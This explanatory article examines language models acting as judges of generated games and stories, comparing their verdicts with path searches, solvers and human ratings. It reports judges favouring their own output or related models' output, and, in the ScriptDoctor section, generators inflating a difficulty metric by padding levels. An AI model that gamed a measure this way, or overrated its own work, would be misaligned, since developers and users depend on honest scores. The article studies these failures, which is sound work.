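# Language models as judges of their own output: agreement with programmatic checks and self-preference

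## What does it mean for a language model to judge its own output?

A large language model (LLM) that has written a game level or a short story can also read the result and score it. Developers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". They use the scores to compare models, discard weak outputs and, increasingly, provide a reward signal for training new models. The model that produces the output is the *generator*, and the model that scores it is the *judge*. If the two are the same model, the judging is *self-evaluation*.

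The plainest reason to use a model as a judge is that human evaluation is slow and expensive, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out. A judge model can score thousands of outputs without anyone reading them. The other reason is that ordinary code cannot test most of what people want from a game or a story. A short program can check whether the player can reach the exit, but not whether the trip is fun. *Real-Time World Crafting* (2025) used a GPT-4.1 judge to score game behaviours that models had written from plain-language requests, because human evaluation was not feasible at that scale. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) used model judges only on tasks that have no single correct answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation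 of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) acknowledges that this is somewhat circular, because people turn to model judges when they lack a known right answer, and without one they cannot easily find out whether the judge is right.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 questions in the MT-bench test. They added votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put one question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time on MT-bench, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also took the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe the possibility that judges favour their own answers. Compared with human voters,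 GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that they had too little data to decide whether the bias existed.

Those judges are now outdated, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still uses the term and reports the effect in recent judges that handle images as well as text. Other papers write "self-bias" or "self-preference", meaning a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. A strong model may prefer its own work because the work is better, and this definition excludes that case.

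### Three judging formats

Suppose a model writes this small level for a puzzle game. S is the start, K a key, D a locked door, E the exit and # a wall.

```
#########
#S..#..K#
#...#...#
#...D..E#
#########
```

The layout looks tidy, and nobody can finish it, because the key lies behind the door that it opens.

In a *pairwise comparison* the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. If it sees this level beside a version with the key next to the start, a competent judge picks the version with the nearby key. It would also pick one or declare a tie if both levels were impossible, so the verdict ranks the levels but doesn't show that either works. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten levels to 4,950 for a hundred. Careful researchers run every pair twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. When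 Zheng and colleagues (2023) swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found consistency between 78.5% (GPT-6 Luna) and 89.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) on ordinary Chatbot Arena answers, which are an easier test than near-identical ones.

*Direct assessment* means giving one output a score on a numeric scale. *RPGBENCH* (2025), which tests language models as engines for role-playing games, uses a typical prompt in which the judge rates how interesting some game content is from 1 to 5 and briefly explains the rating. A judge could give the locked-room level a 4 for its neat two-room plan without tracing a route through it. The scale also has no fixed unit, so one model's 4 may be another's 3. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts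 when the judge model changes. Some teams therefore test the scale before relying on it. *Real-Time World Crafting* tested its judge on 80 handcrafted examples, and the good ones scored significantly higher on all four criteria.

A *rubric* is a single yes-or-no criterion that the judge marks as met or not met. For the level above, one rubric might read "The player can reach the key without opening the door." The right answer is no, and anyone can check it. With rubrics, the judge doesn't have to choose between two positions on the page or use a vague numeric scale. But the criteria have to be the right ones. This level would meet every criterion on a list that covered only the size of the map, the theme and the set of symbols. Researchers also have to decide how to combine the answers. In *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026), an output passes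 only if it meets every criterion. Under that rule, an output with one flaw can pass if the judge is lenient on that one criterion.

### How close the judge is to the generator

Self-evaluation covers several arrangements, and they do not carry the same risk.

The closest form of self-judgment is a follow-up question in the same conversation. For example, the user asks for a level, gets one, and then asks how good it is. The judge's context then includes the request, the earlier drafts and its own previous turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same code as more correct in this setting than in a new conversation, although telling a model that it wrote the code has little effect by itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated a similar effect by putting the same wrong answer (such as 1 + 1 = 3) either in the user's message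 or in the model's own turn and keeping everything else the same. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own turn. So the models often failed to correct errors that they had the knowledge to correct. The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those mistakes when they were presented as somebody else's, and some of the rest may have been too hard for them.

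A user can instead paste the output into a fresh conversation with the same model. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of planted errors found. Reviews in a fresh conversation scored 28.6%, single reviews in the original conversation 27.1%, and second reviews there 21.7%. Only the difference between 28.6% and 21.7% is statistically solid. An earlier version of the paper claimed more, but Song withdrew part of the claim after finding that one run's records could not be verified. The study is small, and perhaps its more useful result is that the model missed more than 70% of the planted errors under every arrangement.

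A fresh conversation removes the history but doesn't change the model's preferences or gaps in knowledge. A judge from the same family, such as a larger version scoring a smaller one, shares some of these because developers tend to build a family on similar designs and overlapping training data. Training can also link the judge to the model it scores, since many small models learn from text written by a larger model, which may then judge their output.

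In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such ties matter. They trained copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on answers from two teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had judges compare the resulting students. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate the two judges give that student. If one judge gives its own student 60% and the other gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%.

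| Tie between judge and teacher | Average excess for the judge's own student |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

The bias weakens as the judge becomes less closely related to the output it is judging, but it can be absent even when the two are closely related. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead of Gemini, the bias was about zero. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier.

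Game developers can use the teacher-as-judge arrangement to build small models that run on a player's own machine. *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* deliberately uses GPT-4o as both teacher and judge, reasoning that a student cannot be expected to beat its teacher and that the teacher's standard is therefore the right one to apply. Because GPT-4o might score its student too generously, the paper also checks its verdicts against human annotators and other models, and finds that the bias carried over only weakly.

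### Yardsticks for a judge

To evaluate a judge, researchers need something to compare it with. The most reliable comparison is a *programmatic check*, a test run by ordinary code, such as a path search, a puzzle solver, or a unit test. *Playability*, for instance, means that a level can be completed under the game's rules, as determined by a programmatic check. *Word2Minecraft* (2025), a system that builds Minecraft levels from stories, runs a breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the start tile by tile, to confirm that the player can reach every objective. Such checks give the same answer every time, but they cover only what someone has been able to write as a rule.

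Coding and instruction-following tests are useful for studying judges of any kind because code can check the results objectively. Pombal and colleagues turned unit tests and instructions such as "no commas" into rubrics, then asked models to judge whether outputs met them. Code had already determined the correct verdicts, so the researchers could count each judge's mistakes exactly.

Statistical text metrics measure properties of the wording. Some, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the overlap between a text and a reference version. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a given model, so low perplexity means familiar text. These metrics are easy to compute and repeatable, but a good story has no reference version to compare it with, and an original one may well have high perplexity.

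Human ratings are the only direct evidence about enjoyment, but people disagree, and their disagreement limits how well any judge can appear to do. How much they disagree depends heavily on the set-up. Three trained annotators marking factual answers against a reference will mostly agree, while a single vote from a passing website user may reflect only that user's mood.

Some studies also check one model judge against another. The murder-mystery researchers compared DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found moderate agreement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges can make the same mistake. Han and Kim tested three low-cost judges from different companies. When each judge picked a winner, all three went against the human vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. Part of the excess must come from careless human votes, but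 the data cannot separate these from mistakes the judges share.

### Measuring agreement on individual outputs

In an invented case, a generator writes 100 levels, and a solver shows that 88 of them can be completed. The judge reads all 100 and passes 95.

| | Solvable | Unsolvable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 10 | 95 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of levels on which the judge and the solver give the same answer. Here it is 85 plus 2, or 87%, slightly below the 88% that a judge would score by passing every level.

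The *false-positive rate* is the share of truly bad levels that the judge lets through. Here it is 10 out of 12, or 83%. (Pombal and colleagues call this the *overestimation rate* when they compute it on the output of one generator.) This rate matters most to a developer who wants the judge to keep impossible levels away from players, and 83% is far too high for that purpose.

*Cohen's kappa* takes raw agreement and subtracts what chance alone would produce. With P<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

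κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

The judge passes 95% of levels and the solver passes 88%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a level 0.95 × 0.88 = 83.6% of the time and both would fail it 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.6% of the time, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.842. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.842) / (1 − 0.842), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of a judge that passes every level.

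The same correction for chance lowers the 2023 result for GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time when ties were excluded, but random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time, so the corrected figure is about 0.70. With ties included, raw agreement was 66% and chance agreement was one in three, which gives a corrected figure of about 0.49.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how lopsided the set is. A much better judge might give the right verdict on nine in ten solvable levels and nine in ten unsolvable ones. On a set split evenly between the two, its kappa would be 0.80. If only two levels in a hundred were unsolvable, the same judge's kappa would drop to about 0.24. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives designed for lopsided sets, PABAK and Gwet's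 AC1. These can overstate how good a judge is. On the 100 invented levels, PABAK is 0.74 and AC1 is about 0.85, even though the judge missed ten of the twelve unsolvable levels.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends instead that, where the right answer is known, the judge's success rate on good items be averaged with its success rate on bad items. The invented judge gets 85 of 88 solvable levels right (97%) and 2 of 12 unsolvable ones (17%), which averages to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper argues for this measure because, when a judge compares two generators, the gap it reports equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates, here 0.97 − 0.83, or about 0.13. If a second generator produced only 68 solvable levels in 100, the true gap would be 20 points, but the judge would report pass rates of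 about 95% and 92%. This calculation assumes that the judge treats both generators equally, an assumption that self-preference would violate.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three evaluator models agreed often on one of their labels because nearly all their answers were "false", but the kappa values showed that they did not agree on which items deserved a "true". Judges with low kappa can also be too strict, as in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which reports 69.2% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.30 between a panel of three model judges and human experts. When the experts marked a rubric as met, the individual judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time.

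### Correlation and rankings

Direct assessment yields scores, which researchers often summarise by their correlation with human scores. Correlation shows whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but not whether they match. If people give a set of levels ratings from 2 to 5 and the judge rates each level exactly one point lower, the correlation is 1 even though none of the judge's scores match the human ones.

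*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three trained annotators at marking 1,994 answers to factual questions against a reference answer. Of the 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average. A second step used kappa to test whether a model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, which was 0.80 on average. Only 27 models passed both steps. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.82 but failed the second step with a kappa of 0.73.

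So a high correlation does not guarantee a high kappa, but the measured shortfall was modest. The nine models that passed on correlation but failed on kappa all had kappas between 0.71 and 0.75. Han and colleagues also describe a larger gap, a correlation of 0.95 with a kappa of 0.45, but only as a hypothetical example. Their judges were given the correct answer, which a judge of a story never has.

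All the figures so far describe *item-level* agreement, or agreement on each output. *System-level* agreement is agreement on the average scores or ranking of generators. A developer who wants to discard bad levels needs item-level agreement, but system-level agreement is enough for choosing between two generators. The usual measure of agreement between rankings is a *rank correlation* such as Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of generator pairs that the judge and people order the same way, minus the share they order differently. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

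The two levels can differ widely. In November 2026, Han and Kim had five judges judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models again. Each comparison had one human vote.

| Judge | Item level (kappa) | System level (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

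Claude Haiku 4.5 scored poorly on individual comparisons but put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the voters. The item-level figures probably understate how well all five judges did, because one person's vote is a noisy reference and the sample contained no human ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. High agreement with Arena voters means that a judge's preferences match theirs, and does not make Haiku a more accurate judge than the larger Opus.

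Averaging many verdicts largely cancels out a judge's mistakes if they affect all generators alike, but not if they always favour the same generator. Han and Kim gave each judge up to 100 comparisons for each of 23 pairs of models on which voters had a clear preference. GPT-6 Luna did not settle on the voters' choice for 16 of these pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not for 8. A judge that overrates its own output always favours the same generator, so a larger sample will not remove the error.

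## How does a level generator combine its own scores with path-finding?

Systems that generate game levels with a language model often test each map in two ways. The model reads the map and scores it, and ordinary code searches for a route from the start to each objective. The search can show that the hero can walk to the castle, but checking whether the story includes a castle requires reading the story. *Word2World* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024) runs both tests on small top-down game worlds and passes the results back to the model for its next draft. The paper reports both scores for six models, so readers can check how closely the two correlate.

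### How A* finds a route

Word2World uses A*, a search algorithm that finds a shortest route across a map. The two levels below differ in one tile. S is the start, E is the exit and # is a wall. The player moves one tile at a time, up, down, left or right.

```
Solvable      Blocked
#######       #######
#S..#E#       #S..#E#
#.#.#.#       #.#.#.#
#.#...#       #.#.#.#
#######       #######
```

For each tile within reach, A* adds two numbers. The first, g, is the number of moves made so far. The second, h, is an estimate of the moves still to go. A common choice for h is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the tile and the exit, ignoring walls. The algorithm always turns next to the tile with the lowest total:

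f = g + h

At the start of the solvable level, the exit is four columns away, so f is 0 + 4 = 4. The tile to the right scores 1 + 3 = 4 and the tile below scores 1 + 5 = 6, so A* goes right, then right again (2 + 2 = 4), until it meets the wall. From there it can only go down, to a tile that scores 3 + 3 = 6. A* examines that tile and then goes back to the one below the start, which also scores 6. After that, every tile along the bottom corridor and up to the exit scores 8, and the finished route has eight moves. No shorter route can exist, because the estimate never exceeds the true distance. A* examines ten of the eleven open tiles on this cramped map (if ties go to the tile nearer the exit), but it can skip most of the tiles on a large open map.

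In the blocked level, A* examines the seven tiles on the player's side of the wall and stops because it can't reach any others. That proves there is no route under the programmer's rules. But if the programmer cuts the search short, "no route" only means that the search hasn't found one yet.

Breadth-first search does not use the estimate and searches outward from the start one move at a time. It also finds a shortest route, but usually after more work. When both algorithms run to the end, they always give the same result on whether a route exists.

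Neither works properly on a level with keys or crates if it tracks only positions. If the programmer counts a locked door as floor, the search wrongly accepts the earlier example, whose key is behind the door. If the programmer counts the door as a wall, the search rejects a solvable level whose key is beside the start. The search has to treat "at the door with the key" and "at the door without it" as different situations. Each extra key, crate or enemy multiplies the number of situations, so developers often simplify the rules to keep the search fast.

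### From a story to a scored map

Word2World first has a language model write a story of four or five paragraphs with eight objectives for the hero. In the published example, a young archer named Lyra must save her village from a sorceress, and her tasks include gathering artifacts and finding an elixir. The model then extracts from the story the characters, a set of tiles such as grass, stream and wooden bridge, and the hero's goals. It also lists the important tiles, the tiles the player can walk on and the objects the player can use. The prompt for each step includes the results of the earlier steps.

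The model draws the map as a grid of letters and digits, first the terrain and then the characters and objects. When Nasir and colleagues asked for everything in one step, far fewer worlds were playable.

Code then repairs two common faults. If a character appears more than once, the code keeps the first copy, counting from the top left, and deletes the rest. If the rows have different lengths, it pads the short ones by repeating their last tile. These repairs make the grid usable but don't consider the story, so the code may delete the copy of Lyra that was in the right place.

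The model then scores the level. Its main score is a direct assessment of coherence between the story and the world. The model receives the story, the tile key and the map, and scores their coherence out of 100. The prompt instructs it to consider whether the map's environment fits the story's setting, whether the characters in the two are similar, and whether the hero's objectives fit the story. Because one number covers all three, a 70 could mean that the forest has become a desert or that the sorceress is missing, which would need different corrections in the next draft.

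The judge is given a grid of letters rather than the picture the player will see. The code chooses an image for each tile only after the last round, by matching the model's description against a library of labelled game art. The coherence score therefore cannot reflect visual faults that Nasir and colleagues note, such as a house squeezed onto a single tile.

A* tests whether the level is playable by looking for paths to all the objectives, and the system records whether it succeeded and how long the shortest path was. In a third test, the model plays the level itself by writing out a sequence of moves, and it earns more reward the closer it ends up to each objective. In every round after the first, the model gets its previous map and the scores and tries to improve on them.

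### What the extra rounds achieved

Word2World produced a playable world in 9 of 10 runs with three rounds and in 6 of 10 with one. Nasir and colleagues conclude that the rounds are important for playability. They may well be right, but ten runs per version is too few to show it. If the extra rounds made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The 90% success rate is also uncertain, since 9 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

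Even if the improvement is real, the scores may not have caused it, because three rounds also give the model three attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and the developer ignores the scores, generates three independent maps and keeps any that A* passes. The chance of getting at least one playable map is then 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Word2World instead revises one map and returns the final version, but the comparison shows how much repetition alone can do. A version with three rounds and no scores would settle whether the scores helped, but Nasir and colleagues did not run one. Their other variants removed the goals, removed the lists of important tiles, merged the two map steps or generated the map directly from the story.

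The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of score. The model received the A* result and its own coherence score together, so either could explain the results. A failed path search is more useful than the coherence score for fixing playability because it identifies a definite fault, and giving a model its own scores as feedback carries additional risks.

### Coherence and playability across six models

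Nasir and colleagues also ran the whole system ten times with each of six models. The last column shows the reward, and the other figures are counts.

| Model | Coherence | Playability | Novelty | Novel and playable | Completed runs | Reward as player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0.26 |
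| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.19 |

These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the table is outdated as a ranking. It is still one of the few places where a generator's coherence scores appear alongside a path-finding result.

The coherence and playability columns rank the six models similarly, but the agreement is not statistically significant. Of the fifteen pairs of models, ten are in the same order in both columns, two are in opposite orders, and three contain a tie. The two reversals are Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the Claude model scores higher on coherence but lower on playability. Spearman's rank correlation (the ordinary correlation computed on ranks) is about 0.76. With only six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant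 at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.76 or more in either direction would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

This agreement is also purely system-level, because Nasir and colleagues report only totals. The judge and A* could each pass 8 out of 10 worlds but fail entirely different ones. A correlation between totals could also arise without good judging, because a stronger model tends to write better maps in every respect.

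It is also unclear how Nasir and colleagues calculated the coherence counts. The judge gives a score of up to 100, but the table has whole numbers up to 10. They may have counted every world above a certain score as coherent, but they do not mention a cut-off. Cut-offs of 50 and 90 could produce very different counts from the same scores.

The counts are also hard to reconcile. Three of the models have more playable worlds than completed runs. Claude 3 Opus has 9 novel worlds and 8 playable ones. If both figures referred to the same ten worlds, at least 7 would be both novel and playable, but the table lists 6. Perhaps a run counted as novel because of one round's map and as playable because of another's, but that is a guess.

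A more basic problem is that Nasir and colleagues never state outright which model scored the worlds. Their description suggests that each model judged its own, since the published algorithm uses a language model at every step, including scoring, and the system is built around a single model. If so, the coherence column compares six different judges as well as six generators. The gap between Claude 3 Opus's perfect 10 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 5 could then reflect the quality of the worlds or how strictly each model scored them. Using one judge for all sixty worlds would remove that ambiguity, although a judge chosen from the six would still be scoring some of its own work.

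Coherence scores hardly changed when Nasir and colleagues varied the length of the story, the number of objectives and the number of important tiles, although path length and most of the other measures rose and fell with them. Perhaps the system keeps its worlds coherent however complicated they become, but it is equally possible that the judge gives similar scores to any world. Deciding between these explanations would require human ratings of the same worlds.

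The reward column is a poor substitute for a path search. A follow-up paper, *GameTraversalBenchmark* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024), tested models on writing out the moves from one objective to the next in 150 Word2World maps. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the standard models, but it ended exactly on the objective only 19% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower than a program that took roughly the right number of random steps. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 68 out of 100 in a preliminary test, compared with 45 for GPT-4 Turbo. When a 2024 model failed to finish a level, it was most likely because the model could not navigate.

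### How independent the path search is

In Word2World, the language model supplies two of the inputs to A*, which are the tiles the player can walk on and the coordinates of the objectives. The path-finding check is therefore not fully independent of the model.

An error in either the list of walkable tiles or the coordinates can make the result meaningless. Suppose that a river divides Lyra's village from the sorceress's lair, and the model lists "stream" as walkable. A* finds a route across the water, and the map passes. If the game uses the same list to move the player, the level can be completed, but only by walking across a river that the story treats as an obstacle. If the model leaves "wooden bridge" off the list, A* finds no route, and a good map fails. The model may also place the elixir in a cave but give the coordinates of a patch of grass next to the start. A* will find a route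 to the grass, and the level passes even if solid rock surrounds the cave.

Nasir and colleagues looked at the positions in the Lyra world and found them correct, but they report no error rate for the extracted positions or lists. The positions are easy to check, because once the model has assigned a letter to the elixir, code can find that letter on the map and read off its position. The walkable list is harder to check, because whether people can cross a stream depends on the story.

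Word2Minecraft, which extends Word2World to Minecraft, uses breadth-first search instead of A*. Both algorithms give the same verdict on a given map, but one breadth-first search from the start finds every place the player can reach, so the code can check all the objectives at once, whereas A* needs a separate search for each. Neither algorithm corrects bad inputs. Minecraft players can also normally dig through walls and build bridges, so unless the level forbids this, a failed search may mean only that the player can't reach an objective on foot.

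For an earlier system, *MarioGPT*, Sudhakaran, González-Duque and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model, on *Super Mario Bros.* levels in which the player's path was marked. The model therefore draws a route with each level, in effect predicting how someone will complete it. They tested these predictions with an A* program that had won a Mario-playing competition in 2009 and has to obey the game's physics and avoid its enemies. The program completed 88.4% of 250 generated levels. Its path differed vertically from the model's by an average of 1.15 tiles in the levels it completed and 4.56 tiles in those it failed.

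The model drew a route whether or not one existed. In one failed level, the path-finding program started in a tight space it could not leave, while the model's path ran outside the level altogether. Many of the model's paths also stay in the air too long. Sudhakaran and colleagues trace this to the training levels, where the marked paths the model learned from probably came from a simplified solver that took little account of gravity.

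### What a path search misses

Nasir and colleagues limited A* to 1,000 iterations in Word2World. If a search runs out of iterations on a playable level, the level counts as a failure and the generator tries to repair it anyway. Most of the 150 maps in their later benchmark are 20 to 40 tiles wide and 10 to 20 high, or 200 to 800 tiles, so a single search should finish within that limit. But the widest maps are nearly 100 tiles across, and a search could run out on one that measured 95 by 25, which would have 2,375 tiles. If the limit covers all eight objectives together, as the wording suggests, each search gets an average of 125 iterations, which could be too few even for a map of ordinary size. Nasir and colleagues raised the limit to 25,000 for the benchmark.

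Time can matter in the same way. The Mario program's performance depends on the computer it runs on, so Sudhakaran and colleagues ran it five times on each level. Only one of the levels it completed needed a second attempt, so the effect was tiny in that case.

**Simplified rules.** The clearest measurement of this problem comes from *Lode Runner*, a 1983 game in which the player collects gold and digs holes to open paths or trap enemies. In *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators*, Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues (2026) wrote a breadth-first search to check new levels quickly. The search leaves out digging, enemies and the order in which the player collects the gold, and only 22.67% of the game's original levels passed it.

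People designed the original levels for a commercial game, so almost all of the failures come from flaws in the check. Bhaumik and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure "perceived playability". The check is too strict because it leaves out digging, and too lenient because it ignores enemies and the order in which gold is collected. A player who takes the wrong piece first may be unable to go back for the rest. The pass rate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share of levels that are playable. The check also affects which levels get generated, because Bhaumik and colleagues reward their generator (a reinforcement-learning system rather than a language model) for gold that the search can reach. Training on that reward does not encourage levels that require digging.

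Researchers sometimes know whether a path-finder overcounts or undercounts playable levels. *Ensemble Learning For Mega Man Level Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats its A* program's count as a lower bound, because the program stops at traps the player could survive with some loss of health and cannot use movable objects. The count also depends heavily on how "playable" is defined. Of 50 generated levels, 98% had rooms that connected from first to last on a coarse plan of the level, but the program completed only 32% when it had to get through the rooms tile by tile. One of the levels it completed still had an area the player could not reach.

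**Softlocks.** A level can be completable and still trap the player. Cooper and Bazzaz (2025), in *Stuck in the Middle*, study softlocks, situations in which the player has neither won nor lost but can no longer reach the goal. One of their test games has a player who drills sideways and down but never up. Under that rule, this level has a softlock:

```
#######
#S....#
#.###.#
#.###E#
#######
```

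A* finds a path right along the top and down to the exit, so the level passes. But a player who tries the left-hand shaft first can never get out.

To rule this out, Cooper and Bazzaz search forward from the start, marking every place the player can reach, and backward from the goal, marking every place from which the player can still win. Any place with only the first mark is a softlock, unless it leads to certain death, in which case the player loses and starts again. In the level above, the two tiles of the left-hand shaft have only the first mark. In a *Super Mario Bros.* level where the player could get stuck between two pipes, their system fixed the fault by adding one block.

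Ruling out softlocks raised the median time to generate a Mario level from 1.6 seconds, with a simple path requirement, to 7.4 seconds. The method covers only movement, so it would miss a softlock caused by wasting the only key. Word2World's maps have no movement softlocks, because a player who can walk from one tile to the next can also walk back. Games with falling, sliding or one-way doors don't guarantee a way back, so players can get stuck.

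When a model invents a game's rules as well as its levels, a successful search can be a sign that the rules are broken. *ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) had language models write complete games in PuzzleScript, a small language for tile-based puzzles. The system uses no coherence score and no model as judge. It compiles each game, runs a breadth-first search through up to a million different game states and returns the result to the model, which gets ten chances to produce a game whose every level needs more than ten moves. The search uses the real game engine, which avoids the problem of simplified rules. Of the models compared, o3-mini met this standard most often, but in only 20% of its trials.

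But the engine enforces whatever rules the model wrote, including the mistakes. In one game by GPT-4o, the player controls a wizard and a rogue at once. The wizard can teleport through walls or destroy a wall directly beside him, and he stays in place when he destroys one. The solver used this quirk to move the rogue alone until one last move would put both characters on their targets. The level works by every measure the system records. Earle and colleagues found that the most complex games tended to be solvable in spite of broken rules, or even because of them. A path search cannot check whether a rule does what the designer intended. They suggest showing frames of play to a model that can read images so it can make that comparison, which would again rely on a model as judge.

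A search produces numbers, such as the length of the solution or the number of states examined, that designers can use as rough guides to difficulty. These numbers don't reliably measure enjoyment, because they are easy to raise without improving the level. When Earle and colleagues' system asked a model for more complex solutions, the model often just added a few rows to the level or scattered obstacles in it. The search took an average of 22,771 steps on o1's games, but only 1,006 on the one that Earle and colleagues single out as tricky but sensible for a human player, a puzzle about pushing, pulling and sliding crates.

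## Do model judges agree with solvers, running tests and players on generated games?

A disagreement between a model judge and a programmatic check can show that the judge is wrong only if both assessed the same property. Suppose a judge gives a level 4 out of 5, but a path search finds no route to the exit. If the prompt asked whether the player can finish the level, the judge is wrong, provided the search uses the right rules. If it asked how well the level fits its story, both results can be correct, since a faithful map of a besieged castle may have no way in.

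### Asking a model whether a puzzle is solvable

The most direct test is to ask a model whether a puzzle can still be solved from a given position, when the answer is already known. *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with four kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their code built a tree of all the positions that legal moves could reach, and counted a position as solvable if any branch below it ended in a solution. Models then judged 500 positions from each kind of puzzle and were not allowed to write a program.

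GPT-4o judged 52.4% of the Sudoku positions correctly, about what a coin toss would achieve. It called nearly every position solvable, so it missed almost all the unsolvable ones.

| Judge | Puzzle | Dead ends caught | Solvable positions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sudoku | 6% | 2% |
| o1 | Sudoku | 73% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Sudoku | 87% | about 48% |
| GPT-4o | Game of 24 | 96% | 30% |
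| o1 | Game of 24 | 96% | 1% |

(The last column is a calculation from the published precision figures. It assumes 250 positions of each kind, which fits the published accuracy.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models tend to assume a solution exists when a task exceeds their abilities. They suggest that results differ between the puzzles because a Sudoku takes many more moves than a Game of 24, so a contradiction may appear only many moves later. GPT-4o's Sudoku results fit that tendency, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking made the opposite error. It rejected nearly half of the good Sudoku positions, so a developer who used it as a filter would discard many sound puzzles. Chen and colleagues also read through o1's mistakes and found that the most common was misreading the information in the puzzle. In one case, a clue listed Joey's cake and the $125 cake as different cakes,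 but o1 treated them as the same one.

Those judges all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones do much better on mazes, though not on every puzzle. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made unsolvable mazes by blocking a tile that every route passes through, so that each differed from a solvable maze by a single tile. They confirmed the result with a breadth-first search. Gemini 3 recognised 95% of the easy blocked mazes and 91% of the hard ones, and GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort recognised 100% and 94%. They also tested Hitori, a puzzle in which the player shades squares until no number repeats in any row or column. Gemini 3 recognised every impossible Hitori board, but GPT-5.1 at low effort recognised only 12%. A judge that is accurate on one kind of level may therefore fail on another.

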